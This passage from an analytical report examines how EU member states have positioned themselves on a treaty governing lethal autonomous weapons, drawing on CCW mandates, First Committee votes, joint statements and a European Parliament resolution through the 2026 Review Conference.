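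The core of the final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference gave the experts two years and left open whether the rules would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

Løvold called the result a non-committal process, which is mostly right, but the new mandate is slightly more than an extension. It is to produce an instrument, whereas the previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument". The choice of verb may also matter less than the all-night argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty, but the Assembly had specified a convention from the start. The CCW's parties specified no legal form, so a party that opposes binding rules can accept the mandate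 and resist a protocol until 2028.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and renewed its call for one. Its criticism matters especially because it works within the CCW process and is an authority on IHL, and IHL is one of the EU's reasons for choosing this forum.

No collective EU statement from the conference has been found. The closest document is the EU's working paper of November 2025, written for "the run up" to the conference. In it, the EU promised to "spare no effort" to fulfil the GGE's mandate, repeated its demand for concrete results by the end of 2026, and did not ask for a treaty.

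By that standard the CCW partly delivered. The September text was a concrete result and arrived on time. The review conference's decision was much weaker, because it postponed the deadline by two years and omitted the "possible prohibition and regulation" that the EU had described as the purpose of the two-tier approach. The new mandate also keeps the consensus rule, so a single government could again block a result in 2028. Campaigners had begun to look for alternatives to the CCW before the conference opened. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine ban and cluster munitions conventions.

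## Differences among member states over a treaty

The EU can leave a treaty out of its statement, but each member state has to vote every autumn on Austria's resolution about LAWS. On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the EU spoke, the First Committee voted separately on a paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on "a legally binding instrument". Of the 27 EU members, 23 voted to keep the paragraph, while Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained. Voting to note these calls is weak support for a treaty, but the result suggests that a small minority keeps the subject out of the EU's statement.

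### Austria and Ireland

Austria wants a legally binding instrument, and in 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW negotiate one. In April 2024 it hosted an international conference on the subject in Vienna, where its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, compared the moment to the one the makers of the atomic bomb faced. Austria argues partly that governments can agree on limits more easily before their armies depend on a weapon. The law of armed conflict does not fully cover its other concerns. The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Austria delivered in the First Committee for 70 states, lists "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives".

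Austria has introduced every General Assembly resolution on LAWS, and these resolutions call for less than Austria wants. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the second resolution did not start treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. Austria's delegate told the committee that the draft was meant to reflect the range of views that states had sent to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*).

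The 2025 resolution was milder in one respect than the 2024 resolution. The 2024 text noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument, while the 2025 text noted his calls "to commence" them and added his remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 resolution "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not order another round of consultations in New York.

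Ireland is one of Austria's closest partners on this. Along with Belgium and Malta, it sponsored the draft when Austria tabled it in 2024 and again in 2025, when no other EU member did. In September 2025 in Geneva, Ireland joined a group of states that declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". That wording does not specify a treaty, so Ireland's sponsorship of a resolution that refers to a legally binding instrument is better evidence that it favours binding rules.

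Austria and Ireland also speak often in Geneva. At the GGE's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research counted at least ten statements by Austria and at least five each by Ireland, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden.

### France and Germany

France proposed the mandate under which the CCW first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration, not legally binding, that would have affirmed that people should keep the final decision on lethal force.

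States can agree on a declaration faster than on a treaty, and they do not need their parliaments to ratify it. A government that would refuse a treaty might still sign a declaration, which can also serve as a first step. But a government could later ignore the declaration without breaking any law, and the governments most likely to do so are the ones that other states most want to restrain.

Both countries then helped write the two-tier approach, which points towards binding rules because a declaration cannot make a weapon illegal. In September 2025 they signed the joint statement calling for negotiations in the CCW. Neither sponsored the resolution, but in November both voted for its paragraphs on the Secretary-General's calls and on future negotiations in the CCW.

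France and Germany therefore want to negotiate an instrument in Geneva, but none of these texts commits them to making it binding. The joint statement uses only the term "an instrument", although it adds that the GGE's draft takes account of the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding. Automated Decision Research cautions that some of the states that accept the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations have not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument. Neither government appears to have returned to the idea of a declaration alone.

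### The votes since 2023

The recorded votes show which governments have reservations, including some that rarely speak on the subject.

| Year | First Committee vote (for-against-abstaining) | EU members that did not vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164-5-8 | None abstained or voted against |
| 2024 | 161-3-13 | Unclear in committee; in the December plenary, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained |
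| 2025 | 156-5-8 | Poland (abstained) |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Unclear |

The UN General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. France, Germany and the United States voted yes, so the five EU members that abstained were not following the United States. A year later, the United States voted no in the First Committee, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania switched to yes.

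The five countries lie along the EU's eastern edge. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Russia, and Romania borders Ukraine, which also abstained in 2024. Ukraine cast no vote on the resolution in committee in 2025, although it had aligned itself with the EU's conventional weapons statement two weeks earlier. The five governments may fear that a new rule would restrict them while Russia ignored it or declined to join. They may also want to avoid ruling out weapons while they are still learning from the war in Ukraine which ones work. Human Rights Watch observed that many of the states abstaining in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI, but did not name them.

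Geography does not fully explain the differences. Finland has the longest border with Russia of any EU member and, like the Baltic states and Poland, decided to leave the mine ban convention. Yet it voted for the LAWS resolution in both years and signed the call for negotiations. One possible reason Finland treats the two kinds of weapon differently is that landmines already have a place in its plans for defending the border, while many of the weapons that a LAWS treaty might prohibit do not yet exist.

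The abstaining governments have said little that helps in choosing between these explanations. No explanation of vote from any of them on the 2024 resolution has been found. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the speakers who explained their votes on LAWS that year, and none of the five governments spoke in its own name. Some may have belonged to a group for which the United Kingdom spoke. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland each explained their own vote on the mine ban resolution in the same session, as did Finland.

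### What the abstaining members object to

The 2025 vote is more informative than the others because the committee also voted on 11 individual paragraphs, at the request of the United States, Iran and Russia. According to the United Nations record, the EU members voted together on six of these paragraphs and split on five.

| What the paragraph does | EU members abstaining |
|---|---|
| Recalls the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on LAWS | Lithuania, Poland |
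| Notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument | Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania |
| Recalls his report and notes the 2025 New York consultations "with appreciation" | Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania |
| Asks the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | Latvia, Lithuania, Romania |
| Puts LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 | Poland |

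Latvia, Lithuania and Romania accepted the resolution as a whole but would not endorse the passages about future negotiations. Japan and South Korea, which also have hostile and heavily armed neighbours, did the same. All five may be willing to discuss the weapons without committing to negotiations.

Poland did almost the reverse, voting for the paragraph on future negotiations and abstaining on the resolution as a whole. It also abstained on the paragraphs that recall the Assembly's earlier resolutions, mention the New York consultations, and keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda. Poland seems to object more to the General Assembly's involvement than to negotiations in Geneva. If so, it holds a strict version of the EU's view that the CCW is the right forum.

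However, Poland also abstained on the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, so the negotiations it has in mind may be about something less than a treaty. And it voted for a paragraph that encourages states to hold "further exchanges" on LAWS but does not specify where.

Estonia changed its position the most. It abstained in December 2024 and voted yes on every paragraph 11 months later. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania probably changed their votes more because the resolution had changed than because their own views had. The 2024 text created a new forum in New York, while the 2025 text ordered no further meetings there and sent the work back to the CCW. The three governments withheld support from the parts they disliked and could then accept the rest.

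These votes also show that an omission from an EU statement is, on its own, weak evidence of a dispute among members and needs support from votes or national speeches. The EU's statement omits a treaty, and its members split when they voted on a mention of one. But its LAWS passage also omits human rights law, even though all 27 members voted for a paragraph affirming that this law applies to autonomous weapons. The omission of human rights law must have another cause, such as a lack of space or the CCW's focus on IHL.

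The abstaining governments' latest positions are harder to establish. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of votes in favour in 2026, but no list of votes by country has appeared. The increase from 156 in 2025 is weak evidence of a change in Poland's position, because totals often rise and fall with attendance. The 2025 resolution gained eight votes between the committee vote and the UN General Assembly plenary less than four weeks later, where it passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

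### Two joint statements

Some governments have also shown their views by signing, or declining to sign, statements organised by others. In October 2022, every EU member except Poland joined Austria's statement in the First Committee. The statement was mild enough for the United States and the United Kingdom to sign too. It called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" without mentioning a treaty, and urged states "to intensify consideration of this issue".

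This joint statement is a likely source of the EU's wording on LAWS in October 2023. The 70 states emphasised that human beings need "to exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement" and said that humans must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. The EU's sentences on control and accountability closely resemble these. Poland, as an EU member, presumably agreed to the EU's wording after declining to sign the joint statement in 2022, so its refusal may have had little to do with human control.

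Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered in Geneva for 42 states, called the GGE's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and proposed settling any remaining differences in the negotiations themselves. This answered the objection that states should agree on the main points before they negotiate. The statement did not mention the General Assembly as an alternative, so a government could sign it without taking a position on the New York track.

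Fourteen EU members joined: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden.

The other 13 were Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Their absence from the statement does not prove that they opposed negotiations. The Netherlands was chairing the GGE and had reason to stay neutral about its own draft. Two months later, Malta sponsored the resolution that looked ahead to negotiations. All of the 13 except Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for that resolution's paragraph on future negotiations.

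The signatures still follow a regional pattern. Only Bulgaria and Slovenia signed among the 11 central and eastern European countries that have joined the EU since 2004, compared with 12 of the other 16 members. This divide is wider than the one in the votes, probably because signing requires an active decision, while a government can vote for a resolution that nearly everyone supports without drawing attention to itself.

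Brazil's statement had 44 supporters as a working paper in November 2025 and 47 in an updated version in September 2026. Automated Decision Research also counted other national and group statements and found that 70 CCW parties, a majority, backed the GGE's text by then. Much of the growth came from outside Europe, since the African Group of CCW parties declared support for a legally binding instrument in March 2026.

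### The European Parliament

The most explicit call for a ban from within the EU came from the European Parliament. In September 2018 it passed a resolution urging the member states, the Council and the High Representative to work towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting LAWS. It also asked them to adopt a common position before the CCW's parties met that November.

The resolution did not bind the governments. The High Representative must consider the Parliament's views but does not have to follow them. The EU did not take up the call when it addressed the CCW's parties two months later.

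The Parliament has more influence over money, because it legislates jointly with the Council on EU spending programmes. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, excludes lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage human targets. The exclusion applies only to EU funding, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money, and the regulation allows funding for defences against one. Even so, all the institutions involved accepted a binding restriction on spending while the EU's statements in New York avoided calling for a binding instrument.

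### What the members wanted from the Review Conference

No national speeches on LAWS by EU members at the November 2026 Review Conference have surfaced, so the best guide to their positions is what they had asked for beforehand. At least 14 members had called for negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the GGE's text. Austria and Spain wanted those negotiations to produce a binding instrument, which Spain had named as the ultimate goal in 2023. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania had declined a year earlier to endorse even the prospect of negotiations, while Poland had accepted it as long as the work stayed in Geneva.

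Support for a treaty at the conference was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count at the mid-point, and Ziegler reported that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding ban, while the United States and others were opposed. EU members are 27 of the convention's 128 parties, so unless many of the 98 were observers, a good number of EU governments must have been among them, probably including several that had not signed the 2025 statement.

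The 14 signatories had asked to negotiate an instrument, and the final mandate to "elaborate" one met part of their request. Neither their statement nor the mandate specified whether the instrument should be binding.
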